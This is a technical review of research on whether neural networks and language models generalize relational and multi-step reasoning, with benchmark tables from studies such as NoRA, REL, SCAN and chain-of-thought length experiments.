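If the last row of a puzzle starts with 3 and 4, ARLC represents them as the vectors z³ and z⁴. When the rule is addition, it binds these vectors to get z⁷ and looks for the answer closest to that result. It subtracts with an inverse operation. Each rule has 12 slots, six to add and six to subtract, and ARLC learns in training which panels go in which slots. It tries every learned rule on the first two rows, where the answers are known, and gives more weight to the rules that fit.

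Hersche and colleagues compared ARLC with two language models on ordinary three-by-three puzzles and on enlarged ones with ten columns and values from 0 to 999. All the systems received the correct numbers instead of images.

| System | Three columns, all rules | Ten columns, all rules | Ten columns, arithmetic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 85.0% | 74.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 93.2% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
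| ARLC, learned rules | 98.6% | 82.8% | 95.3% |
| ARLC, programmed rules | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

The figures for learned rules are averages over five training runs. ARLC trained on values up to about 50, and the researchers extended the range to 1,000 without retraining by adding vectors to its dictionary. The learned rule still applied because binding means addition whatever the numbers are. Adding vectors was not enough for wider grids, because the rules needed 22 slots instead of 12.

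The advantage over GPT-4 is very large on arithmetic but only about six points overall. The language models could often pick the right answer from a puzzle's other attributes even when they got the arithmetic wrong. They are also old (the GPT-4 version dates from June 2023), and they were prompted to return only the missing numbers, so they couldn't write out their working. The comparison therefore shows the value of building addition into a model, but it is a poor guide to how language models of late 2026 would perform.

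ARLC assumes that sums and differences can express every rule, which is true of these puzzles but not of family relations. For hybrids that learn general logical rules, the problem is instead the number of possible rules. If each rule combines two relations to produce a third, 10 relations allow 1,000 possible rules and 50 allow 125,000.

### When chaining relations is not enough

The grandmother example used a rule of this kind:

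Grandparent(X, Z) if Parent(X, Y) and Parent(Y, Z).

When every rule combines two relations into one, a model can find a path between two people and repeatedly replace two neighbouring links with a single link. Problems in CLUTRR, a widely used benchmark of family relations, can be solved this way. The training problems need at most four steps and the test problems up to ten, and several specialised models do well on the benchmark.

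Das, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *When No Paths Lead to Rome*, argue that such results are too favourable because several of these models have path-chaining built into their design. Their benchmark, NoRA, presented at NeurIPS, includes problems that also need facts from outside the path. For example, suppose John is Mary's child, lives in Rome, and goes to school with Eve. Under the rules, schoolmates are under age and under-age children live with their parents, so Mary lives in Rome. The path from Mary to Rome goes through John, but the proof also needs his link to Eve, which is not on that path.

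Das and colleagues trained models on problems with at most six steps and two off-path links, then tested them on harder ones. An answer counted as correct only if it listed every relation that held between the two people or places in question:

| Model | Problems like those in training | More than six steps | At least three off-path links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Transformer, one relation per pair | 88.5% | 74.1% | 6.0% |
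| Edge Transformer, several relations per pair | 90.0% | 49.3% | 3.7% |
| NBFNet, a graph network | 57.6% | 53.1% | 0.9% |
| EpiGNN, a graph network | 52.0% | 60.4% | 0.9% |
| R-GCN, a graph network | 34.7% | 67.2% | 3.2% |

The Edge Transformer keeps a state for every pair of nodes and updates the pair (X, Z) from the pairs (X, Y) and (Y, Z) for every possible Y. This suits the grandmother rule, but the number of combinations grows as n³ for n nodes. The design does not restrict the model to paths, so its low scores on off-path problems reflect a failure to learn a general method rather than an inability to represent one. The test left out models that can only follow paths, because their design prevents them from solving these problems.

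The middle column is less reliable than it looks. Two of the graph networks scored higher on longer problems than on problems like those they were trained on, probably because randomly generated long problems tend to be easier in other ways. When Das and colleagues held two other measures of difficulty fixed, the Edge Transformer's accuracy fell from above 80% at four steps to between about 20% and 60% at six.

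The off-path result has held up better. In a second version of the benchmark, the researchers built every test problem by joining training problems. A model that could combine what it had learned could therefore solve all of them, but the models still did badly. OpenAI's o3, a language model from 2025, also struggled with off-path problems, even when the prompt included all the rules. In another data set, about diseases, genes and drugs, EpiGNN beat the Edge Transformer on the off-path test, so the ranking of architectures depends on the rules they have to learn.

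### Graph foundation models

Each network described so far was trained on a single kind of problem. A graph foundation model is trained on many graphs, such as social networks, molecules and citation records, so that it can be used on new ones. *Graph Foundation Models* (2025), a survey, divides these models into those meant for any graph, those for a single domain and those for a single task.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Graph Foundation Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies four kinds of shift that these models face. The structure or features of the graph can change, for instance when nodes have far more links than in training. The domain can change, along with how people collected and labelled the data. Extra information such as text or images can be missing. The task can also change, for example from classifying people to predicting which of them will become friends.

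Linked items can be alike in one domain and different in another. Papers that cite each other are often about the same topic, so averaging the features of a paper's neighbours helps to classify it. But fraudsters may be linked mostly to honest customers, and the same averaging would make them look honest. Training on both kinds of graph can therefore make a model worse at one of them, which researchers call negative transfer.

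Existing models handle different kinds of graphs in several ways. AnyGraph contains several expert networks and sends each graph to the ones that best predict its links. OFA describes nodes and links in words so one network can process both molecules and citations, but it needs good descriptions. GraphAny fits simple linear classifiers to the labelled nodes of each new graph and learns only how to combine their predictions. It can handle any number of features or classes but needs some labels from the new graph.

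Language models can divide almost any text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but Li and colleagues note that nobody has found an equivalent set of units for graphs. It is also unclear whether larger models and more data bring predictable gains, as they do for language. Most of the theory assumes that training and test graphs come from the same distribution. The survey supports the idea that models can learn reusable patterns from varied graphs, but no model yet works reliably on all graphs.

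### How much structure to build in

Built-in structure limits the functions a network can learn. If the right function is still among them, the network needs fewer examples to learn it and is less likely to learn a shortcut instead. But more data won't help if the structure excludes the right function, which is why the standard CoRelNet cannot learn "greater than".

Some network structures make certain functions harder to learn, but not impossible. On the character puzzles, the relation network did badly with rules about three objects after training on 10,000 examples, even when the test used familiar characters. With 100,000 examples it generalised well, except in the hardest tests. More data can therefore make up for this kind of mismatch between structure and task, if the developer can get it.

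Many tasks need features as well as relations. To solve 5z + 2 = 9, a network has to use the numbers themselves as well as how the terms relate. Altabaa and colleagues therefore ran an Abstractor alongside an ordinary Transformer encoder for mathematics problems, and let the final layers use both. The combined network learned faster than a Transformer of about the same size on all five types of problem tested. However, access to features also makes it possible again for the network to learn shortcuts. The test problems were of the same types as the training problems, so the gain is evidence of faster learning rather than of better generalisation to new types of problem.

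Before choosing a design, a developer can change one thing at a time to see what the right answer depends on. If replacing every object with a new one leaves the answer the same, as renaming a family does, a strict bottleneck is reasonable. If removing a fact off the path changes the answer, as removing Eve would, a model that only chains links is the wrong choice.

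## Do language models reason over relations they have not seen?

Language models answer many questions about relations correctly, even though they lack the relational structure that designers build into networks such as the Abstractor. They might do this by representing how things are related and computing what follows, or by reproducing answers from similar sentences in their training data. Experiments on models' internal states show that they do compute, at least in problems with a few items. But familiar content still affects their answers, and their accuracy can fall to chance on rules that involve many items.

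### What the two explanations predict

Suppose a researcher tells a language model that Alice has a daughter called Beth and Beth has a daughter called Carol, then asks how Alice is related to Carol. A model that computes with relations should do just as well when the three people are called Zub, Kev and Mip, whereas one that relies on familiar wordings should do worse, because its training data contains few sentences about people with those names.

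Another test changes the content of a problem but keeps its logical form. "Whales are larger than minnows" and "minnows are larger than whales" have the same form, so a model that computes the answer should reason equally well from either, while a model that relies on familiar wordings should do worse with the false statement.

Varying the number of linked items is a weaker test. A model that matches wordings should fail on chains longer than those in its training data, but a model that computes the answer may also fail because it has a limited number of layers.

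### Three people with made-up names

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested 11 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. Each prompt stated two relations among three items and asked about a relation that followed from them. The 14 settings covered family trees, orderings such as age, equivalences, and signed interactions like those in biological networks. The models received no worked examples or further training, and Qwen3's thinking mode was off.

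The models ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Those with more than about 10 billion reliably inferred the unstated relations in most settings, and they did as well with random three-letter names as with ordinary ones. Only five of the 11 models were that large, so the threshold is approximate.

To find out how the models did this, Qin and colleagues copied vectors from one prompt into another. A Transformer computes a vector for each word at each layer. One prompt described Alice, her daughter Beth and Beth's daughter Carol, and the other described Daisy, Eve and Fiona, who were related in the same way. The researchers replaced the vectors for the first "Beth" with those for "Eve".

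The model now answered as if Eve's mother were Alice and her daughter were Carol, so Eve had taken Beth's place in the family. If the model had stored "has mother Daisy" as a fact about Eve, it would have answered that Eve's mother was Daisy. The model must therefore represent a person's place in the family separately from their name.

The two parts combine by addition:

vector for a name in a role ≈ name part + role part.

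Subtracting a name's vector as grandmother from its vector as granddaughter therefore leaves only the difference between the roles. When the researchers added this difference to Alice's vectors and subtracted it from Carol's, the model answered as if the two had swapped roles.

A further experiment tested when the model combines the two relations. It mostly stores each stated relation separately and combines them when it processes the question. In some cases, especially in family trees, it seems to partly combine them while processing the statements.

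These experiments are strong evidence of computation, because changing the internal states changed the answers as the researchers predicted. However, they cover only three items at a time, and relations such as "mother" are very common in training data.

### Completing a pattern from examples

A harder test is to work out the rule from examples. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B problems such as "A B A, C D C, E F ?", with arbitrary tokens in place of the letters. The model chose the right token 95% of the time. The researchers traced this to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that compare tokens and copy information between them:

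1. **Abstract a variable.** In early layers, heads compare the third token of each example with the two before it. The second A matches the first token, so the heads label it "first item" without passing on that it is an A. The second C gets the same label.
2. **Find the pattern over variables.** In middle layers, heads at the end of the prompt attend to the third token of each example. Both have the label "first item", so the heads predict that label for the missing token.
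3. **Retrieve the matching token.** In later layers, heads find the first item of the unfinished example, which is E, and the model outputs it.

If the examples were "A B B, C D D", the label would be "second item" and the answer would be F.

To test the first two steps, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as "A B A" and "B A A". Both prompts end in the same token, but it repeats the first item in one and the second in the other. Copying the heads' output from one prompt into the other pushed the model towards the answer for the other rule, so these heads represent the variable rather than the token.

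The first step works much like an Abstractor, although nobody built it into Llama. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on similar puzzles to find out what produces this step. They altered each network's internal label for the third token and measured how often the answer switched to the other rule. The answer almost never switched after training on 200 examples, but always did after training on 100,000.

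Li and Webb also introduced a spurious cue by letting each token appear in only one role during training. Networks trained this way with 100 tokens and two rules did well on new puzzles that kept each token in its training role, but failed when the roles were reversed. Networks trained with larger vocabularies passed both tests. With 100 tokens and no such cue, raising the number of rules from two to ten increased the share of switched answers from 5% to 95%.

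The mechanism appeared even in networks without attention, so varied data matters more than architecture on this task. But the small networks applied the rule differently from Llama, so the results may not carry over fully to large models.

### Longer chains and misleading content

Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer (2025), in *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models*, tested models on a wider range of relations, using 13,640 problems with made-up words. In a typical problem, the model is given that COR is the same as WUG and WUG is different from LOM, and has to answer whether COR is the same as LOM. Guessing would score 50%.

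| Relations | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT OSS 20B | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same, different | 70.6% | 83.2% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Same, opposite | 55.2% | 61.3% | 91.1% | 93.6% |
| More than, less than | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Before, after | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Contains, is part of | 92.6% | 98.6% | 86.8% | 98.6% |

The near-perfect scores on "more than" are weaker evidence of relational reasoning than they seem, because a model can often compare the two ends of a chain without following it. The largest item appears only on the "more" side of the statements, and the smallest only on the "less" side. With "opposite", each occurrence reverses the answer, so the model has to take account of every statement.

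On problems about sameness, difference and opposition, the Llama models fell from top scores with one statement to about chance with five. The GPT OSS models lost only about ten points. Part of the gap may be because the GPT OSS models are trained to reason step by step before answering, whereas the Llama models had to answer yes or no at once. Shuffling the statements made little difference overall, so the models weren't simply relying on the order of the words.

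Made-up words remove the influence of prior knowledge. Liu, Prior and colleagues (2025) measured that influence in *ReCogLab* by comparing how well models reasoned from true statements, false statements and statements about random strings. The models, including GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, did best with true statements and worst with false ones, with random strings in between. Some did worse than chance on false statements, presumably because they answered from what they knew about the objects.

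This result suggests that the models combine the premises with prior knowledge, which acts as a spurious cue when the premises contradict it. If they only matched wordings, they should have done badly on random strings, and if they only computed answers from the premises, content should not have affected them.

Liu and colleagues also asked the models how many links separated two people in a network of friends. In large networks, the models were reliable only up to about six links. Adding people reduced accuracy much more than adding the same amount of irrelevant text, so prompt length was not the main problem.

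Some problems are difficult even when they take only two steps. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced Generalized Associative Recall, a set of 384 tasks that combine facts in the prompt with general knowledge. In one task, a biro is Frida Kahlo's and a telephone is Meryl Streep's, and the model must complete a sentence about what the artist does not have. It has to recall that Kahlo is an artist, find that she owns the biro, rule it out and answer that the telephone is for communicating.

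GPT-4 averaged 71.5% on the benchmark but scored below 40% on the hardest combinations. The models did much better on the separate parts of these problems. Among the Llama models, accuracy improved proportionally more with size on the parts than on the whole problems.

Ni and colleagues also found attention heads in one of the models, Vicuna-33B, that represent whether a statement is true or false. Interfering with the heads they identified significantly changed performance. A model can therefore have a mechanism for relational reasoning and still fail on many combinations. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

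### The reversal curse

An earlier finding, the reversal curse, seemed to show that language models don't understand relations at all. *Putting reasons back into reasoning* recounts the best-known example, in which GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but could not say who her son was.

That failure involved a fact the model had learned in training. More recent models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. In the test by Raemaekers and colleagues, even the Llama models had top scores on one-statement problems about sameness and opposition, such as whether B is the same as A if A is the same as B. The larger models in the cognitive-maps study could also identify both Alice's daughter and Beth's mother from the same sentence.

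The two directions of a relation still rely on different parts of a model's memory. When Qin and colleagues edited a few of the stored values to make a model name Daisy as Beth's mother, it continued to name Beth as Alice's daughter, because nothing in the model forced the two answers to agree.

These results show that the reversal curse is poor evidence about how models reason from relations stated in the prompt. Because the tests put every fact in the prompt, they don't show whether newer models have overcome the curse for facts learned in training.

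### Raising the number of items in a relation

*Relational complexity* is the smallest number of independent items that must be considered at once to apply a relation. If a missing figure in a Raven's puzzle depends on two others in its row, the complexity is 2. If it depends on two in its row and two in its column at once, the complexity is 4. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) introduces REL, a benchmark designed to vary this number while controlling for other sources of difficulty, such as prompt length. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2, which were leading models in late 2025.

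The algebra tasks are Raven's puzzles made of numbers, with eight possible answers, so guessing scores 12.5%. When all the numbers were equal or each row went up by a fixed amount (complexity 1 and 2), accuracy reached 91% even on 30-by-30 grids. In another type of puzzle, which has complexity n in REL, every row contains the same n numbers in a different order. On 30-by-30 grids of this type, the accuracy of Claude and Gemini fell to about 12%, and GPT-5.2's dropped by almost 40%. When the last number in each row was found by adding some of the others and subtracting the rest, only GPT-5.2 beat chance on nine-by-nine grids, with 21%.

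Language models sometimes do better on larger puzzles. In one set of three-dimensional puzzles, each number is the sum of four earlier ones, whatever the puzzle's size. The models' scores rose from 56–64% on the smallest puzzles to 77–87% on larger ones, probably because larger puzzles show more examples of the rule.

In the main biology task, the models had to find distantly related species that had independently evolved the same stretch of DNA. Average accuracy fell from 35% with four such species to 1% with 25. In chemistry, the models averaged 65.7% when deciding whether molecules shared a formula, 38.1% when finding their largest common structure and 26.0% when listing the missing molecules with a given formula. The first two tasks both have complexity 2, so something other than complexity must explain the difference between them, such as the difficulty of comparing structures.

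Raising the limit on reasoning from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens added only two or three percentage points on the algebra puzzles tested and 0.4 points on the chemistry tasks. One worked example added three to seven points in chemistry. Step-by-step instructions for the biology task raised accuracy from 45% to 65% with four species but made no difference with 25.

### Does complexity explain the failures?

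The REL paper concludes that current models have trouble holding many items together at once. Its results show that accuracy often falls as a given rule involves more items, but the evidence that this difficulty causes the drop is weaker.

REL counts complexity inconsistently. It assigns a complexity of 2 to checking whether 50 molecules share a formula, because a model can compare them one at a time. A model can also add a row of numbers one at a time by keeping a running total, but REL counts every number in the row toward the complexity of that task.

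The measure also predicts difficulty poorly across different rules. With five-digit numbers, GPT-5.2 scored 91.2% on reordered rows with a complexity of 9, but only 24.8% on row sums with a complexity of 3. In a separate task on how protein mutations interact, GPT-5.2 was more accurate with four mutations than with three for all three proteins tested at both levels, but its accuracy fell sharply with five.

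The scoring method could explain the whole decline in the main biology task, because an answer counted as correct only if it listed exactly the right species. A model that judged each relevant species correctly 77% of the time, independently of the others, would get all four right 35% of the time and all 25 right about 0.1% of the time, and the tested models did no worse than that.

### Whether the findings conflict

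The cognitive-maps study and REL both tested Llama 3.1 70B, so the difference in their results can't come entirely from using different models. Llama was one of the large models that handled two stated relations among three items. Its scores on two of REL's algebra rules were:

| Rule | 3 by 3 | 9 by 9 | 15 by 15 | 30 by 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each row rises or falls by a fixed amount | 91.2% | 86.4% | 85.6% | 81.6% |
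| Each row reorders the same numbers | 64.8% | 55.2% | 29.6% | 14.4% |

The two rules use grids of the same size, so prompt length alone doesn't explain the steeper fall in the second row. A model can succeed with three relatives and still fail with 30 reordered numbers, because the second problem requires much more computation.

Llama got only 64.8% right even on the smallest reordered grids, which have three numbers per row. These grids have no more items than the family problems, but the model has to discover the rule instead of reading it in a sentence. Finding a rule and applying it are separate sources of difficulty. When Claude failed on larger grids of this kind, it often switched between possible rules until it ran out of tokens. When it settled on a rule, the rule was usually right, and Claude then almost always found the missing number.

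Results also depend on the model's generation. GPT OSS did far better than the Llama models on chains of opposites, and GPT-4's low scores on two-step recall are a poor guide to current systems. But newer models also did poorly on REL, and none of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

There is good evidence that large models can apply familiar relations to new items, but much less that they can reason over new relations. The tests with made-up names still used relations such as "mother", "opposite" and "larger than", whose rules the models could have learned in training. A stronger test would define a new relation in the prompt, state how it combines with others, and vary the number of items separately from the number of steps.

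## Does step-by-step reasoning extend to longer and new problems?

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. It can help with an unfamiliar problem if each step is familiar. For example, a model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German can translate English into German by writing the French sentence first, even if it has never seen an English sentence paired with a German one. In experiments, chains of thought have worked on problems three times as long as those in training, although accuracy fell as the problems grew longer. They have also failed almost completely on new combinations of two familiar steps.

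### Composition before chains of thought

Researchers were testing whether networks could combine familiar parts long before language models wrote out their reasoning. Lake and Baroni introduced the best-known test, SCAN, in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). It pairs commands with actions, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts that the networks of the time were almost perfect on a random sample of commands, but did very poorly on commands that required longer action sequences than those in training, or that combined other words with a verb they had only seen alone.

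That verb was "jump", which appeared only by itself in the training data, while other verbs appeared in commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice". A person who learns a new verb can immediately understand it when someone adds "twice". The networks could not, and *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes this to their memorising patterns that held in the training set. One such pattern was that nothing ever followed "jump".

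Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed the training instead of the network. They trained a standard Transformer on a long series of small tasks, each with a few example commands and a new command to carry out. The meanings of the words changed from task to task, so the network had to work them out from the examples. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. It almost eliminated errors on new combinations of words:

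| SCAN test | Errors after ordinary training | Errors after meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Commands like those in training | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| New uses of "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| New uses of "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| New uses of "opposite right" | 100.00% | 0.06% |

However, the meta-trained network got every answer wrong when the action sequences were longer than those in training. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task as a whole resembles the training tasks, even if the command within it is new. The method may still extend to longer sequences. In a separate test with an invented language, a network trained this way handled sequences longer than its examples 77.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for people.

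### A bound on multi-step errors

In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) worked out when a model that has learned only single steps can solve problems that need many. In their theory, the model reads a state, which is the problem and the steps written so far, up to a fixed length. It adds the next step to the state and repeats. The training data contains examples of each step but no complete chains or answers to the full problem.

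Let T be the number of steps, k the number of tokens in each step and B the largest possible loss. Let Rᵢ be the model's average loss on step i when every earlier step is right. Then

risk on the full problem ≤ (B · k / ln 2) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T).

The proof starts from the first wrong step. The state before that step is still correct, so the error counts towards Rᵢ. The model always writes its most probable token, so if that token is wrong, the right one had a probability of at most a half. This adds at least ln 2 to the loss on that token, or (ln 2)/k to the average over the step. A step with average loss Rᵢ therefore goes wrong with probability at most k · Rᵢ / ln 2. Adding these limits over all the steps and multiplying by B, the largest possible loss, gives the bound.

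The factor in front of the sum doesn't depend on T, but the sum usually grows as steps are added. Liang, Yuan and Zhou constructed a task in which every single-step error reaches the final answer, so no general argument based only on those errors can avoid this growth.

The most important condition is that each written state contains everything the next step needs. If the next operation is to reverse a string, the state must include both the string and the instruction to reverse it. The steps must also come from the training distribution; otherwise, the bound gains an extra term for each step, measuring how much a model's loss on that step can differ between training and use. The theory covers models that learn from worked examples, but not reinforcement learning or methods that search through several possible chains.

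### How errors add up

If each step has a 1% chance of error, independent of the other steps, and any error spoils the answer, a 50-step answer is right with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. With a 0.1% chance of error per step, the probability rises to 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. Even if the errors are not independent, the probability is at least 50% in the first case and 95% in the second, because the chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the error rates. Making each step slightly more reliable can therefore make long answers much more accurate.

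Liang, Yuan and Zhou tested their theory by further training Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, to apply sequences of operations to strings of symbols. The five operations included reversing a string and removing duplicates. Some versions of the model learned to write each step, while others learned to give only the answer.

| Training problems | Steps written? | 3-step test | 5-step test | 7-step test | 9-step test |
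|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| One step | No | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Three steps | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three steps | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

Writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy, but accuracy still fell faster as problems got longer than a constant error rate per step would predict. The model trained on single steps solved 91.8% of three-step problems. At the same error rate per step, it would have solved 0.918³, or about 77%, of nine-step problems, but it solved 22.3%. Steps within longer problems must have been harder, probably because the model had to keep track of a longer list of remaining operations than any in its training data.

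The model could also use an operation in new combinations. When string reversal appeared only in the one-step training problems, the model's accuracy on nine-step problems was 87.1% with written steps and 5.5% without them. In the same test on the other four operations, accuracy with written steps was between 67% and 80%.

One test of the condition about the state used models trained to write steps that left out the current input and the remaining operations. Average accuracy fell by about one percentage point on three-step problems, but from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step problems.

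### Letter puzzles where new combinations fail

Zhao and colleagues got a very different result with small models trained on letter puzzles from a system called DataAlchemy. These models also wrote intermediate steps, but they almost always failed when they had to apply familiar operations in a new order.

For the test on a new sequence, the models trained on advancing the letters twice, advancing and then rotating, and rotating and then advancing. They were then tested on rotating twice. They wrote the correct intermediate string every time but almost always gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues attribute such errors to the models following the most similar sequence from training. The training data also contained a spurious cue. An initial rotation was always followed by an advance, so a model could choose the second step after a rotation without reading the instruction.

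In another test, models trained only on advancing and then rotating had to rotate first and then advance. They got every answer right but every intermediate step wrong. For the string APPLE, the trained order gives NCCYR and then CCYRN, while the requested order gives PPLEA and then CCYRN. The order doesn't affect the answer, so a model can repeat the steps it learned and still be right. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the written reasoning is correct.

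The models recovered quickly after further training in which about 0.015% of the examples showed the new sequence. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the training distribution determines what a chain of thought can do. But the models would also be expected to recover quickly if they had already learned both operations and needed only a few examples to break the link between them.

### Why the two experiments disagree

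The letter-puzzle results are consistent with the theory, because the bound is useful only if each step resembles one seen in training. Qwen3-4B wrote out the current string and the remaining operations, so the last step of a long problem looked much like a one-step problem. In the letter puzzles, no training example rotated a string that had just been rotated. Qwen3-4B was also trained on five operations in many different orders, so the next operation was hard to predict from the last.

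Qwen3-4B also had the advantage of broad pretraining, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues also trained two pretrained models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, on their puzzles and found similar trends.

The letter puzzles are strong evidence that narrow training can produce fluent steps without a general method, because the researchers knew exactly what their small models had seen. Models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters behaved similarly, so increasing their size did not solve the problem. But they were all trained on very narrow data, whereas a frontier model's training data contains a vast range of problems that use the same operation in many different contexts. The mathematical proofs that AI systems found in 2026 would be hard to explain if frontier models always failed on new combinations.

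### Position encoding and loops

Models can fail on new lengths even when the operations are familiar. Zhao and colleagues' models, trained on four-letter strings, failed on strings of three or five letters and tended to add or remove letters to make four. Models trained on only one number of steps also failed when that number changed.

Position encoding may be one reason Transformers can fail on longer problems. Attention compares words without regard to their order, so most Transformers add information about each word's position. Absolute encoding gives every position its own vector. If the training texts have at most 20 words, the network never learns how to use the vector for position 30.

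Another cause is that a Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of computations in sequence before it writes a token. A chain of thought gets around this limit because the network runs again for every token. A looped Transformer instead runs the same layers repeatedly before answering, so it can do more computation for a longer problem without more parameters.

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested both features on a puzzle in which five people hold balls of different colours and repeatedly swap them in pairs. The network must name the ball each person holds at the end. It trained on problems with 2 to 10 swaps, learning only from the final answers and writing no intermediate steps.

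| Network | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 7 layers | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Looped, 1 layer | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Larger ordinary, 12 layers | 38.1% | 0.0% |
| Larger looped, 4 layers | 99.4% | 35.1% |

The two smaller networks used about the same amount of computation in training, and both were perfect on new problems with 2 to 10 swaps. Loops therefore helped the network handle longer problems, but even the best looped networks were close to guessing on 40 to 80 swaps. The researchers also helped the looped networks by setting the number of loops equal to the number of swaps.

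These networks had no position encoding. When Jung and colleagues added absolute encoding to the small looped network, its accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps fell from 90.6% to 18.0%. In the table, each swap is a single token. When each swap was a whole sentence instead, the network without position encoding failed to learn even short problems. The network with absolute encoding learned the short problems but solved only 0.3% of those with 11 to 19 swaps.

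### Why looped networks break down

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) investigates why looped networks eventually fail. The networks started from one item and followed a list of relations, such as "parent of" and then "employer of", to reach another item. In one design, the network stored the current item in a fixed place and moved along the list by one relation per loop. It still did this on lists somewhat longer than any in training.

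On much longer lists, the stored information deteriorated. With inputs of 30 tokens, the network got only 5.5% of the steps right in a stretch just beyond the training length. When the researchers replaced its internal state with the state from a matching 20-token input, accuracy on those steps rose to 83.6%. The network could still carry out the steps, but its record of the current item was no longer in a form it could use.

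Liang, Jin and Pan also give a more general version of the calculation for 50 steps. Let hₖ be the chance that step k goes wrong when all earlier steps are right. The chance that K steps in a row are right is then

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_K).

This holds whether or not the errors are independent, because each hₖ is already conditioned on the earlier steps. If hₖ rises as the chain gets longer, accuracy falls faster than it would if hₖ were constant. The networks rarely recovered from a mistake, so an early error usually affected every later step.

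A network can also solve long problems without following every step. Suppose two steps in a long problem are to multiply a number by 10 and add 1, then multiply by 5 and add 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50. Starting from s, the result is 50s + 6, which always leaves a remainder of 6, so the network can ignore everything before these two steps. On such arithmetic, some networks succeeded on longer problems even though the researchers could find little trace of the early intermediate values. Swapping balls is a stricter test, because a swap never erases information about who held what.

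### When a learned strategy changes

In the experiments so far, models learned from correct answers or worked steps. Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. The model writes several solutions, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. The program doesn't check the reasoning, so the model can learn any strategy that leads to right answers.

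In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) studied which strategies carry over to harder problems. They gave the language model Qwen2.5-7B a short program and its output, and asked for several inputs that would produce that output. Suppose the program replaces each digit with its difference from the next, and the last digit with its difference from the first. If the output is 22, the input must be two digits that differ by 2, such as 20, 31 or 42. Pang and Wang call working out the input from the output in this way derivation. The alternative, enumeration, is to guess whole inputs and check them one by one.

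After training, the model scored about 91% on new programs of the same general kind and used derivation in 85% of its answers. Pang and Wang then made the problems harder. Accuracy stayed above 80% when they asked only for more solutions, but on three harder sets, the share of answers that used derivation fell below 50%. Accuracy was lowest, at 6.0%, when the programs changed the length of the input. In most of the failures, the model kept guessing until it reached its token limit.

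Mixing in an equal number of problems with exactly one solution raised accuracy on the length-changing programs to 25.2% and the share of derivation from 48% to 92%. Over three training runs, average accuracy rose from 5.3% to 21.7%. This is surprising because the added problems are less like the test, which requires several solutions.

Pang and Wang's explanation is that guessing earns much less reward when a problem has only one solution. For a five-digit input, only one guess in 100,000 is right. They define p as the model's chance of succeeding from a given point in its answer, and show that each token should be credited with the change it makes to p. A step that rules out many inputs at once raises p more than one wrong guess does. Rewarding only final answers can therefore still favour better reasoning, especially when lucky guesses are rare.

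Adding programs with several solutions did not have the same effect, so greater variety alone doesn't explain the gain. With three single-solution problems for every ordinary one, the model used derivation even more often but was less accurate. It made more calculation errors and sometimes gave too few solutions.

The study shows that a model can learn a good strategy and then stop using it on harder problems, but it is weak evidence of how common this is, because Pang and Wang chose a model that suited the experiment. They excluded Llama-3.1-8B because it reached only 27.1% on the familiar problems, and Qwen3-4B because it reached 97.8% almost immediately. Even with the added problems, Qwen2.5-7B failed on about three-quarters of the hardest set.

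The evidence of transfer to ordinary mathematics is also limited. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 35.1% before training, 35.9% after training on the original problems and 39.8% after training on the mixture. But some of these tests are very small, and on MATH500, which has 500 questions, accuracy was 76.0% before training and 75.8% after training on the mixture.

### Which reasoning skills transfer

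Supervised training on worked solutions can also carry over to other tasks. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of reasoning: deduction, which draws conclusions from rules; induction, which finds a rule from examples; and abduction, which looks for the most plausible explanation of an observation. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters on solutions that two larger models had written for symbolic puzzles of each kind.

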